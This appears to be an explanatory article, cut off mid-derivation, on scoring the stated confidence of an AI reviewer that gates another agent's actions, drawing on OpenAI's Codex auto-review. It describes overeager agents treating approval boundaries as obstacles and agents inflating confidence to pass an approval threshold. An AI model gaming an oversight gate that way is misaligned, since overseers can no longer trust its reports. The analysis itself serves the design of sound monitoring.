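# Scoring an agent's confidence when it approves or rejects actions

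## What does it mean to score an agent's confidence in a verdict?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a stated probability once the outcome is known. Statisticians and meteorologists developed these rules to judge forecasts, especially of rain. The same formulas can score an AI agent that approves or rejects a proposed action and states its confidence. The rule calculates a number from the agent's verdict, its stated confidence and the correct verdict. Developers can use that number to compare agents or to train them. The choice of formula matters because an agent that adapts to its score will report whatever confidence scores well, and under some formulas that differs from what it believes.

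### A review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask permission to go beyond those limits. Users used to have to either answer each request themselves or switch on a mode with no limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system OpenAI released in April 2026, in which a second Codex agent answers the requests in the user's place.

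OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how the product handles a request. When the main agent asks to run a command that needs network access, for example, Codex sends the reviewer the request and a compact transcript containing the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action. The transcript leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer may run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does, and it returns a decision with a rationale. The command runs if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer denies it, the main agent receives the rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user.

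The reviewer approves nearly every request it receives. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped for the user. Trębacz and colleagues measured a 99.1% approval rate for requests sent to the reviewer in real internal traffic.

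That figure can't show how good the reviewer is, since a reviewer that approved everything would reach 100%. So the team also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases with known answers. It denied 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent was about to transfer data it shouldn't, weaken security or do something irreversible.

According to Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), the record of a review holds a status, a risk level in words from "low" to "critical", an estimate of how far the user authorized the action, and the rationale, none of which is a stated probability. An early version used a numeric risk score and automatically approved only actions that scored below 80, according to a copy of *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced the reviewer. But a risk score isn't the probability of any particular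 event, so nobody can check it against an observed frequency.

Asking the reviewer for a probability is therefore an addition to the OpenAI case. Two approvals can look identical in the log even if the reviewer was nearly certain about one and unsure about the other. A probability would show which one a person might have wanted to check.

### Two roles and four outcomes

The *acting agent* proposes an action, and another agent, the *reviewer*, gives a verdict of approve or reject. The reviewer's *stated confidence* is the probability it reports that its verdict is right. An operator may also ask the acting agent how likely the action is to succeed and use the answer to decide whether the agent may proceed.

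An action can succeed without being acceptable to the user. An acting agent may be right to be 95% sure that a command will delete a folder, even though the user would have refused the deletion. The agent's confidence can therefore serve as a reason to allow an action only if "success" is defined to include that the user would have wanted it.

Leaving both jobs to the same agent also has a drawback. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is trained to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The acting agent therefore has an *approval stake*, meaning that it gains something from approval apart from any score for accuracy.

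A verdict can turn out in four ways.

| Verdict | The action was acceptable | The action was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | correct approval | false approval |
| Reject | false rejection | correct rejection |

An action is "acceptable" here if a well-informed judge would consider it acceptable afterwards, whether or not approving it was a reasonable decision at the time.

Confidence is easier to score when all reports are on one scale, the probability that the action is acceptable. "Approve, 90%" means that the reviewer gives the action a 0.9 chance of being acceptable. "Reject, 90%" means a 0.9 chance of being unacceptable, and so a 0.1 chance of being acceptable. In general, the *implied probability* is c for an approval with confidence c, and 1 − c for a rejection. "Approve, 55%" and "reject, 55%" therefore have implied probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which are much closer together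 than those of "approve, 55%" and "approve, 99%", despite the opposite verdicts.

### Calibration and resolution

An agent has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. *Resolution* is how well its stated confidence separates the cases that turn out well from those that turn out badly. An agent can easily have one without the other.

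Suppose 990 of 1,000 requests are acceptable. (This split is invented, because OpenAI's approval rate doesn't establish how many of its requests were acceptable.) A reviewer that reports 0.99 confidence that each request is acceptable, without reading any of them, is perfectly calibrated. But it has no resolution, because it reports the same number for the ten bad requests as for the rest. A second reviewer reports 1.0 for 980 acceptable requests and 0.5 for the remaining 20, half of which are bad. It is also perfectly calibrated, but an operator can use its reports to decide which requests to check.

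The first of these reviewers is like a weather forecaster who takes each forecast straight from the historical record for the date. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note that such a forecast is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is.

In current agents too, calibration can improve without resolution improving. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had 15 models carry out tasks and rate their own confidence. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, a close relative of resolution that measures how often a success received higher confidence than a failure, had generally improved on simulated customer service. It had not improved on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks with web browsing and file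 handling, and had worsened in some of the newest models. The agents gave their ratings after finishing the tasks, but a system that grants permission has to ask beforehand, when the agent knows less, so the results apply to it only loosely.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest report

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a reported probability once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery write the condition for properness as S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected reward for reporting P when the forecaster believes Q. Strict properness requires that the two sides be equal only when P = Q.

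The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". Lower is better. (Some authors add up the squares over both outcomes, which doubles the number, or flip the sign so that higher is better. Neither change affects what follows.) Suppose that a reviewer believes an action is acceptable with probability 0.8, and let r be the probability it reports. Its expected Brier score is

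0.8 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × r²

= r² − 1.6r + 0.8

= (r − 0.8)² + 0.16.

The squared term is zero only at r = 0.8, so an honest report has the lowest expected score, 0.16. Claiming certainty gives 0.20, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. For any belief p, the last line becomes (r − p)² + p(1 − p), so the proof holds generally. The second term is the uncertainty in the case itself, which no report can remove.

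Now compare a rule that looks just as reasonable: pay the agent the probability it gave to whatever happened, r points if the action was acceptable and 1 − r if not. With the same belief of 0.8 the expected reward is

0.8 × r + 0.2 × (1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r,

which rises all the way to r = 1. The honest report earns 0.68 and a claim of certainty earns 0.80. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online course book on forecasting, give the same example with snow: someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of it should report 100%. They also describe the repair neatly. Multiply out the Brier rule and what appears is this same linear reward minus a quadratic punishment, which makes the last steps towards 0 or 1 cost more than they bring in.

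Plain accuracy falls between these two cases. Under this rule, the reviewer earns a point whenever the side it called more likely turns out to be true. If its belief is 0.8, every report above 0.5 has the same expected score. No report scores better than the honest one, but others tie with it, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. An agent trained on accuracy alone gets no signal about whether to say 55% or 99%.

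The other standard choice is the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and in practice it differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes near-certain reports that prove wrong. If a reviewer reports a 0.99 probability that an action is acceptable and the action proves unacceptable, its Brier score is 0.98, and a report of 0.999 would raise that only to 0.998. The same two reports have logarithmic scores of −4.6 and −6.9 (using natural logarithms), and a report of 1 receives an infinite penalty.

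The Brier score also distinguishes the two calibrated reviewers on the 1,000 invented requests. The reviewer that always says 0.99 averages 0.0099, while the one that flags 20 doubtful cases averages 0.005, about half as much error. These differences look tiny because almost any reviewer does well on average when bad actions are rare.

### From a probability to a verdict

A probability doesn't yet settle whether to approve. That depends on what the two errors cost. Write A for the cost of a false approval, R for the cost of a false rejection, and p for the probability that the action is acceptable. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Approving is cheaper when

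(1 − p) × A < p × R,

that is, when p > A / (A + R).

The right-hand side is the *approval threshold*. It is 0.5 if the two errors cost the same, 2/3 if a false approval costs twice as much as a false rejection, and 0.75 if it costs three times as much. A lecture slide from LMU Munich illustrates the 3:1 case with a bank loan, where accepting a bad borrower costs 3 and refusing a good one costs 1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody needs to know either one in dollars.

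The cost of an error should be how much worse it is than the right decision on the same action. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people easily measure the entries of a cost table from different baselines. In his example of a card transaction, refusing a legitimate purchase annoys the customer, which he counts as a $20 loss, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a $20 benefit. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 purchase, a false approval is therefore $1,020 worse than the right decision and a false rejection is $40 worse, so the bank should approve the purchase only if the probability that it's legitimate is at least 0.96. For a $50 purchase, the threshold is 0.77.

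A reviewer should sometimes reject an action that it thinks is probably acceptable. With a threshold of 0.75, a reviewer that gives an action a 0.7 chance of being acceptable should reject it, but is only 30% confident that the action is unacceptable, so its honest report is "reject, 30%". This report is coherent and correctly implies a probability of 0.7, but it looks like a mistake, and a form that accepts only confidences of 50% and above would not allow it. A person or a language model may also take "how sure are you of your verdict?" to mean "how sure are you that rejecting is the wise choice?" and answer 90%. Anyone who collects such reports should ask for the probability that the action is acceptable, or at least explain what it means for a verdict to be right.

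The formula also assumes that p can be trusted. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states that for a calibrated model, the best threshold is the relative cost of a false positive, which here is a false approval. This does not hold without calibration. Suppose a false approval costs 3, a false rejection costs 1, and a reviewer says 0.8 for actions that turn out acceptable only 70% of the time. A threshold of 0.75 approves these actions at an expected cost of 0.9 each, while rejecting them would have cost 0.7. The Munich slide reports a real example from the German loan data, where the threshold with the lowest measured cost for one common learning method was far from the theoretical 3/4.

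Resolution also lowers the total penalty for errors. Suppose a false approval counts three times as much as a false rejection. The reviewer that always says 0.99 approves all 1,000 invented requests, including the ten bad ones, for a total penalty of 30. The reviewer with 20 doubtful cases rejects those 20, which stops all ten bad actions but also blocks ten good ones, for a total penalty of 10.

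Scoring rules also contain implicit thresholds. Flores and colleagues show that when many users with different cost ratios act on the same report, the Brier score corresponds to their average loss if every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally common. They also show that the logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and near 1. A rule's *threshold weighting* is the weight it gives to each possible threshold, and it matters for whether the two kinds of error can carry unequal penalties.

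### Three questions about one report

Was the verdict right? A single case can answer that, provided someone can establish the truth about the action.

A single case can't show whether a reviewer's confidence was accurate. If a reviewer rejects an action with 70% confidence and the action proves harmless, the verdict was wrong, but the confidence may still have been right, because a well-calibrated reviewer is wrong in about 30 of every 100 such rejections. Judging calibration or resolution takes many confidence reports, and very many where bad actions are rare.

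Whether an agent has reason to report its confidence honestly depends on the scoring rule and on what else the report affects, so a record of past accuracy can't settle it. A strictly proper rule gives an agent reason to state its belief, but the belief may still be poor. An agent can sincerely believe 0.8 about actions that turn out acceptable half the time. A proper rule also doesn't account for benefits outside the score, such as permission to act. Suppose an agent believes its action has a 0.70 chance of success, but the system only lets it proceed if it reports at least 0.75. Suppose also that we learn whether the action would have succeeded even if it is blocked. Reporting 0.75 worsens the agent's expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. If permission to act is worth more to the agent than that, it does better by exaggerating.

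## Which rules turn a verdict and its confidence into a score?

A reviewer reports a verdict and a confidence, but the Brier and logarithmic scores apply to a single probability. Some scoring rules therefore convert the verdict and confidence into the probability they imply, and score only that. Others add points for a correct verdict, and some examiners use a short table of marks.

### Four reports under four rules

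Suppose four reviewers judge the same proposed action and report "approve, 90%", "approve, 60%", "approve, 10%" and "reject, 90%". A form that accepts any number from 0 to 100 allows the third report, in which the reviewer approves an action it considers almost certainly unacceptable.

Each cell below gives the score if the action turns out acceptable, followed by a slash and the score if it turns out unacceptable.

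| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score | Correctness plus Brier | Certainty-based marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve, 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | −0.11 / −2.30 | 0.99 / −0.81 | 3 / −6 |
| approve, 60% | 0.16 / 0.36 | −0.51 / −0.92 | 0.84 / −0.36 | 1 / 0 |
| approve, 10% | 0.81 / 0.01 | −2.30 / −0.11 | 0.19 / −0.01 | 1 / 0 |
| reject, 90% | 0.81 / 0.01 | −2.30 / −0.11 | −0.81 / 0.99 | −6 / 3 |

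"Correctness plus Brier" gives one point for a right verdict and subtracts the Brier score. The certainty-based marks come from an exam-marking scheme with three confidence levels.

"Approve, 10%" and "reject, 90%" get the same Brier score whatever happens, because both imply a 0.1 probability that the action is acceptable. If the action would delete a customer's database, the first reviewer lets it run and the second stops it, yet both score 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The logarithmic score also treats the two answers the same. Both rules give an agent a reason to state good probabilities but not to choose the right verdict.

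### Making the verdict count

One fix is to accept only confidences between 50% and 100%. A reviewer that thinks an action has a 10% chance of being acceptable then can't report "approve, 10%". Its best approval is "approve, 50%", which has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while "reject, 90%" has an expected score of 0.09. The reviewer therefore gets the best expected score by giving the verdict it thinks is more likely to be right.

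The other repair is to pay for correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward to train language models that answer questions:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

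An honest report (q = p) has an expected score of p². In the example, "reject, 90%" scores 0.81 on average and "approve, 10%" scores 0.01. Since p² rises with p, the agent maximizes its expected score by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that both the choice of answer and the honest confidence are optimal.

Their proof answers a natural worry about open questions. Under the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Under the combined reward, this trick earns 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36. (In their experiments, training on the combined reward improved calibration at little or no cost in accuracy.)

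Both repairs favor the more probable verdict, which in effect sets the approval threshold at 0.5. This is a problem when one kind of error is worse than the other. With an approval threshold of 0.75, the honest report on an action with a 0.7 chance of being acceptable is "reject, 30%". The restricted range rules out that report, and the combined reward gives it an average score of only 0.09, compared with 0.49 for "approve, 70%".

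An operator who wants a different threshold can ask the agent only for the probability that the action is acceptable, score that probability with the Brier rule, and compare it with the threshold to get the verdict. The scoring rule then doesn't need to reward a verdict, because the agent doesn't give one separately.

### Why the logarithmic score needs more care

Since the logarithmic score is also strictly proper, it might seem that it could replace the Brier score in the combined reward. Damani and colleagues warn that it can't. With one point for correctness, an honest report would earn on average

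p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose a user asks an agent which file broke a software build, and the agent's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Naming that file and stating 60% confidence scores 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. Naming a file that doesn't exist and stating 0% scores exactly 0, which is higher even though the answer is useless. The best guess needs about a 65% chance of being right to score higher than a deliberately wrong answer.

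This happens because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes an agent for being right at low confidence. An agent that states 1% and turns out to be right loses 4.6 points and gets back one for correctness. Had it been wrong, it would have lost only 0.01. With the Brier score, the penalty for being right at a given confidence is never more than one point larger than the penalty for being wrong, so the point for correctness covers the difference. More generally, a proper rule works here if its penalties have an upper limit and the reward for correctness is large enough. The spherical score, a less common proper rule, also has such a limit.

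The problem can't arise between two verdicts. A reviewer that believes an action is acceptable with probability 0.9 can honestly report "approve, 90%" or "reject, 10%". Both reports imply the same probability, so the logarithmic term is the same for both and averages −0.33. Correctness adds an average of 0.9 for approving and 0.1 for rejecting. In general, changing the verdict swaps the terms p ln p and (1 − p) ln(1 − p) but leaves their sum unchanged, so the more probable verdict scores higher by 2p − 1 on average, where p is its chance of being right.

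A reviewer that knows one of the two verdicts is wrong also knows the other is right, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. This no longer holds if the reviewer must also name the rule an action breaks or suggest a safer command, because it can then give an answer it knows is wrong without knowing the right one.

### Keeping the two scores apart

Evaluators can also score the verdict and the probability separately. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) did this in *CUAAudit* for five models that audit computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. Each auditor saw the user's instruction and the final screenshot, and gave a probability that the agent had completed the task. A cut-off on that probability determined whether the verdict was "done" or "not done". Sumyk and Kosovan scored the verdicts by accuracy and the probabilities by Brier score, using the benchmark's own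 success check as the truth.

Accuracy and the Brier score can rank auditors differently. On Windows Agent Arena, a set of Windows tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the higher accuracy (0.75 against 0.71 for GPT-4o), but GPT-4o had the better Brier score (0.091 against 0.099). On OSWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet again had the higher accuracy (0.79 against 0.77) and GPT-4o the better Brier score (0.074 against 0.081). On the macOS tasks, GPT-4o did better on both measures.

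The combined reward would resolve these disagreements, since its average is accuracy minus the Brier score. On the Windows tasks, that average is 0.651 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.619 for GPT-4o. But it gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of Brier score, and an operator may have no reason to weight them equally.

The published figures also need some caution. If the cut-off was one half, every wrong verdict had a squared error of at least 0.25, so GPT-4o, which was wrong 29% of the time, can't have had a Brier score below 0.0725. Its reported score of 0.091 isn't far above this floor, so most of its mistakes must have come with probabilities close to 50%. That would be impressive for a model working from a single screenshot. The spread reported with this score, 0.006, is also far too small to be the standard deviation across tasks, which is how the paper defines it.

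### Marks for three levels of certainty

A reviewer may not need to report an exact percentage. Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced a simpler scheme at University College London in 1994, mainly for medical students answering true/false questions. The student answers and then picks one of three levels of certainty.

| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 |

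Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for users of the online course platform, advises students to choose level 1 below 67%, level 2 between 67% and 80%, and level 3 above 80%. These cut-offs follow from the marks. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected marks are

level 1: p

level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6.

If a student has probability p of being right, level 2 gives a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, or p > 2/3. Level 3 gives a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, or p > 0.8. A student who is 75% sure expects 1 mark at level 2 and 0.75 at level 1 or level 3.

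A shortcut is to compare only neighbouring levels. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds one mark if the answer is right and subtracts two if it's wrong, so it raises the expected score when the odds of being right are better than 2 to 1. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds one mark or subtracts four, so it raises the expected score at odds better than 4 to 1. Every level in a table is worth using only if each step up needs better odds than the step before.

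In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin describes a similar-looking table that someone had published and mistakenly credited to his project. It has the same marks for right answers, but it fails this test because its penalties are 1, 2 and 3. Each step up in certainty adds one mark if the answer is right and takes away one if it is wrong. All the cut-offs therefore fall at 50%, and a student should either claim the highest certainty or leave the question blank. Anyone who honestly chose level 1 or 2 would score worse than a classmate who always claimed to be sure.

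The original table suits true/false questions because its three levels divide the range from 50% to 100% confidence fairly evenly. Confidence doesn't fall below 50% on these questions, since a student who thought an answer less likely than that would switch to the other one. For questions with more options, Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which lower the cut-offs to 1/2 and 3/4.

There is some evidence that certainty-based marks measure more than a count of right answers does. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, examined 17 medical exams, each with more than 300 students, and compared scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. The correlation between the halves was 0.859 for certainty-based marks and 0.814 for the number right. Certainty-based marks on one half also predicted the number right on the other half slightly better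 than the number right on the first half did. But these results use marks adjusted slightly upward for students who had misjudged their own certainty, rather than the raw marks.

The table works unchanged for approve and reject, but it's coarse. In the invented set of 1,000 requests, 990 of them acceptable, a reviewer would report nearly every approval at level 3, and 85% and 99.9% confidence would be scored the same way. Adding a fourth level, worth 4 marks and with a cut-off of 99%, would require an extra penalty of 99 marks, bringing the score for a wrong verdict to −105.

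### Stating a confidence target

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a related scheme for testing language models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong, which makes guessing better than admitting ignorance. They would have each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering has an expected score of

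p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a target of 2/3.)

For a reviewer, "I don't know" could mean passing the request to a person. Alternatively, an operator could give a rejection 0 points, a correct approval 1 and a false approval −t/(1 − t). The reviewer should then approve only if the action's chance of being acceptable exceeds t. This marking scheme gives the approval threshold A/(A + R), with R = 1 and A = t/(1 − t). Setting the target t to 0.75 deducts 3 points for a false approval, which matches the 3:1 case.

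Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target written into the instructions. When the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, no single model is best, because a cautious model scores better under some penalties and a bold one under others. When the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every target by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target.

A single answer under this scheme shows only whether the agent's confidence was above or below t. Asking at several targets shows more, and the examination table uses two. The penalty for a wrong answer grows by 2 at level 2 and by another 4 at level 3, which are the values of t/(1 − t) for targets of 2/3 and 0.8. Choosing level 3 means accepting both bets, in addition to the mark that level 1 gives for a right answer with no penalty for a wrong one.

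As the number of targets grows and the bets shrink, the table becomes a continuous rule. Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, derive one in which an examinee who states confidence x earns x points if right. For honest reporting to give the best expected score, the penalty for a wrong answer has to grow at the rate x/(1 − x), which makes it logarithmic. On a question with two options, a wrong answer loses 0.62 points at 60% confidence, 1.71 at 90% and 3.92 at 99%. The formula would make the penalty infinite at 100%, so they set it at 5 by hand, which is just high enough that an examinee who is 99% sure still expects a better score from saying 99% than 100%. A reviewer whose confidence in its approvals is mostly between 99% and 100% would need finer steps than whole percentages.

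### Why calibration error makes a poor reward

Researchers often summarize calibration in one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the reports into bins, usually ten, by stated confidence and calculate the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

ECE is useful for diagnosis but is a bad basis for rewarding an agent. A reviewer that always reports the overall share of acceptable requests, like the first invented reviewer with its 0.99, has an ECE of zero. Rewarding a low ECE can also encourage dishonesty. Suppose a reviewer has given 100 verdicts at 80% confidence, of which only 60 were right, and now faces 100 cases that it is certain about and will get right. If it honestly reports 100% on these, its ECE is 0.10. If it reports 80% on them too, 160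 of its 200 verdicts at 80% are right and its ECE falls to zero, but its average Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.14 to 0.16.

A pooled ECE can also cancel out errors that matter. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured agents' confidence during runs of up to 50 steps and found that pooling the measurements hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

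The Brier score avoids the first problem because it contains resolution as well as calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability* here is an error, the average squared gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, so lower is better. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each bin's share of right answers and the overall share, so higher is better. *Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share, or base rate, and nothing the agent reports can change it. (With real data, the split is exact only if all reports within a bin are equal.)

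The split explains why the two calibrated reviewers of the 1,000 invented requests have different Brier scores, 0.0099 and 0.005. Both have a reliability error of 0 and an uncertainty term of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. They differ only in resolution, which is 0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.49² = 0.0049 for the reviewer that flags 20 doubtful cases and 0 for the other.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show how much this difference matters in practice. In their study, a small language model with about two billion parameters answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a given passage, and got 81% right. Alves and Vermeersch compared several ways of attaching a confidence to each answer. For each method, they looked for a cut-off above which at least 95% of the answers were right, and measured what share of the answers could go out without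 human review.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Share automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 62.1% |
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 15.4% |
| Separate small decision model | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Same model as judge, in a second call | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.5% |
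| Model's own stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Constant at the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | – |

The trained classifier has the worst ECE in the table, yet it automates by far the most work. The model's own stated confidence has one of the lowest ECEs, but it took only eight different values across all the answers, most of them near the base rate. No cut-off on it reached 95% accuracy.

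The Brier score doesn't rank the methods by usefulness either. The trained classifier scores the same as a constant because its reliability error cancels out its resolution. But an operator can correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the numbers without changing their order. When Alves and Vermeersch did this, the classifier's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of any method. The Brier score for the model's own stated confidence stayed at 0.15, because rescaling can't make a score separate right answers from wrong ones if it didn't already.

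The study is weak evidence of how well a stronger model would judge its own answers, since the same small model produced both the answers and the two prompted ratings. The classifier also had the advantage of training on about 75,000 answers already marked right or wrong. On six datasets it had not trained on, it could automate only 20.7% of the answers at 95% accuracy, even with a new cut-off chosen for them, but no other method exceeded 0.4%. Both authors work for the consulting company that funded the study.

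## Can the penalties for the two kinds of error differ without rewarding dishonest reports?

Yes, an operator can penalize a confident false approval twice or ten times as heavily as a confident false rejection, and the reviewer can still get its best expected score by reporting what it believes. To do this, the scoring rule has to change the scores for acceptable and unacceptable actions together. Multiplying only the penalty for false approvals fails because the reviewer responds by changing the number it reports, the point at which it approves, or both.

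### What a multiplier does to the report

Suppose an operator thinks false approvals are three times as bad as false rejections. The operator uses the Brier rule to score the implied probability that the action is acceptable, but triples the penalty when the reviewer approved an action that turned out to be unacceptable. Reviewers may only report confidences of 50% or more, because otherwise they could avoid the tripled penalty by writing "reject, 10%" instead of "approve, 90%".

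Take a reviewer that gives an action a 0.9 chance of being acceptable. If it approves with confidence r, its expected penalty is

0.9 × (1 − r)² + 0.1 × 3r².

The slope of this expression, −1.8(1 − r) + 0.6r, is zero at r = 0.75. The reviewer therefore gets the lowest average penalty, 0.225, by reporting "approve, 75%". The honest report, "approve, 90%", has an average penalty of 0.252, which is higher than even the 0.25 for "reject, 50%".

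The rule also leads to wrong verdicts. If a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the reviewer should approve an action when it believes the action is more than 75% likely to be fine. Under this rule, it approves only above about 88.4%. For any belief between 50% and 88.4%, its best-scoring report is "reject, 50%", so an operator who reads that report can't tell whether the reviewer thinks the action is 50% or 85% likely to be fine.

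If the operator triples the penalty on every unacceptable action, whichever verdict the reviewer gave, the best report for a belief p is p/(3 − 2p). This passes 0.5 exactly when p passes 0.75, so the verdict is now right. The reported confidence is still wrong, because a belief of 0.9 again becomes a report of 0.75.

This kind of reweighting is sound when only the decision matters. In *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that weighting the training loss by how serious each error is leads logistic regression, boosting and neural networks to the right binary decision, even if the seriousness varies from case to case. They apply the method to pretrial detention, where a court must decide whether to detain each defendant.

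An operator who knows the weight could try to undo the distortion by reading a report r as a belief of 3r/(1 + 2r), which turns 0.75 back into 0.9. But this works only if the agent fully adjusted its report. If the agent ignored the penalties and honestly reported 0.9, the operator would read it as 0.96.

Another tempting rule doubles the Brier loss of every approval, right or wrong. Doubling a whole score doesn't move its lowest point, so a reviewer that approves still states its true confidence. The trouble is in the choice of verdict. An honest approval has an expected loss of 2p(1 − p), while "reject, 50%" always costs 0.25. The reviewer approves when

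2p(1 − p) < 0.25, that is, when p > 0.854,

although a 2:1 cost ratio calls for a threshold of 0.667. A reviewer with a belief of 0.8 expects to lose 0.32 by approving honestly, so it reports "reject, 50%" instead. If the form accepted confidences below 50%, things would be worse. "Reject, 10%" would cost half as much as "approve, 90%" whatever happened, and the reviewer would never have a reason to approve anything it was less than certain about.

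### Doubling the penalties in the marking table

The examination marking scheme with three levels of certainty seems safer to experiment with. From the lowest level to the highest, it gives 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right verdict and 0, −2 or −6 for a wrong one. Suppose the operator doubles the penalties for wrong approvals to 0, −4 and −12 and leaves the marks for rejections unchanged.

The expected marks for approving are then p at level 1, 6p − 4 at level 2 and 15p − 12 at level 3. Level 2 beats level 1 above p = 0.8, and level 3 beats level 2 above p = 0.889. In the original table these cut-offs were 0.667 and 0.8, so the reviewer now needs to be surer before it claims level 2 or 3.

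But the reviewer still approves everything above a belief of 0.5. At a belief of 0.51, the expected mark is 0.51 for approving at level 1 and 0.49 for rejecting at level 1. Doubling the penalty didn't affect that choice because the penalty at level 1 was zero.

It helps to line up all six reports from the surest rejection to the surest approval and look at each step between neighbours.

| Step | Change if acceptable | Change if unacceptable | Worth taking above |
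|---|---|---|---|
| reject, level 3 → reject, level 2 | +4 | −1 | 0.2 |
| reject, level 2 → reject, level 1 | +2 | −1 | 0.333 |
| reject, level 1 → approve, level 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| approve, level 1 → approve, level 2 | +1 | −4 | 0.8 |
| approve, level 2 → approve, level 3 | +1 | −8 | 0.889 |

The verdict changes only at the middle step, from the least confident rejection to the least confident approval. To move the approval threshold to 0.667, the operator has to make the reviewer lose 2 marks instead of 1 at that step if the action is unacceptable. Deducting one more mark for a wrong approval at every confidence level achieves this, making the scores −1, −5 and −13 and leaving the other four steps unchanged. Raising the penalties only for confident errors would change how much confidence the reviewer states but not which actions it approves.

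### Building a score from simple decisions

Each row of that table is an approve-or-reject decision with its own threshold. All proper scoring rules for two outcomes have this structure, which gives a general way to construct asymmetric ones.

Start with an operator who has an approval threshold of c. Suppose it loses c if it approves an unacceptable action, 1 − c if it rejects an acceptable one, and nothing if it decides correctly. By the formula A/(A + R), it should approve when the probability of being acceptable exceeds c/(c + 1 − c), which is c. Now imagine one such operator for every threshold between 0 and 1. All of them read the same report q, and each approves if q is above its own threshold. The reviewer's loss is the total of their losses, with a weight w(c) on each threshold:

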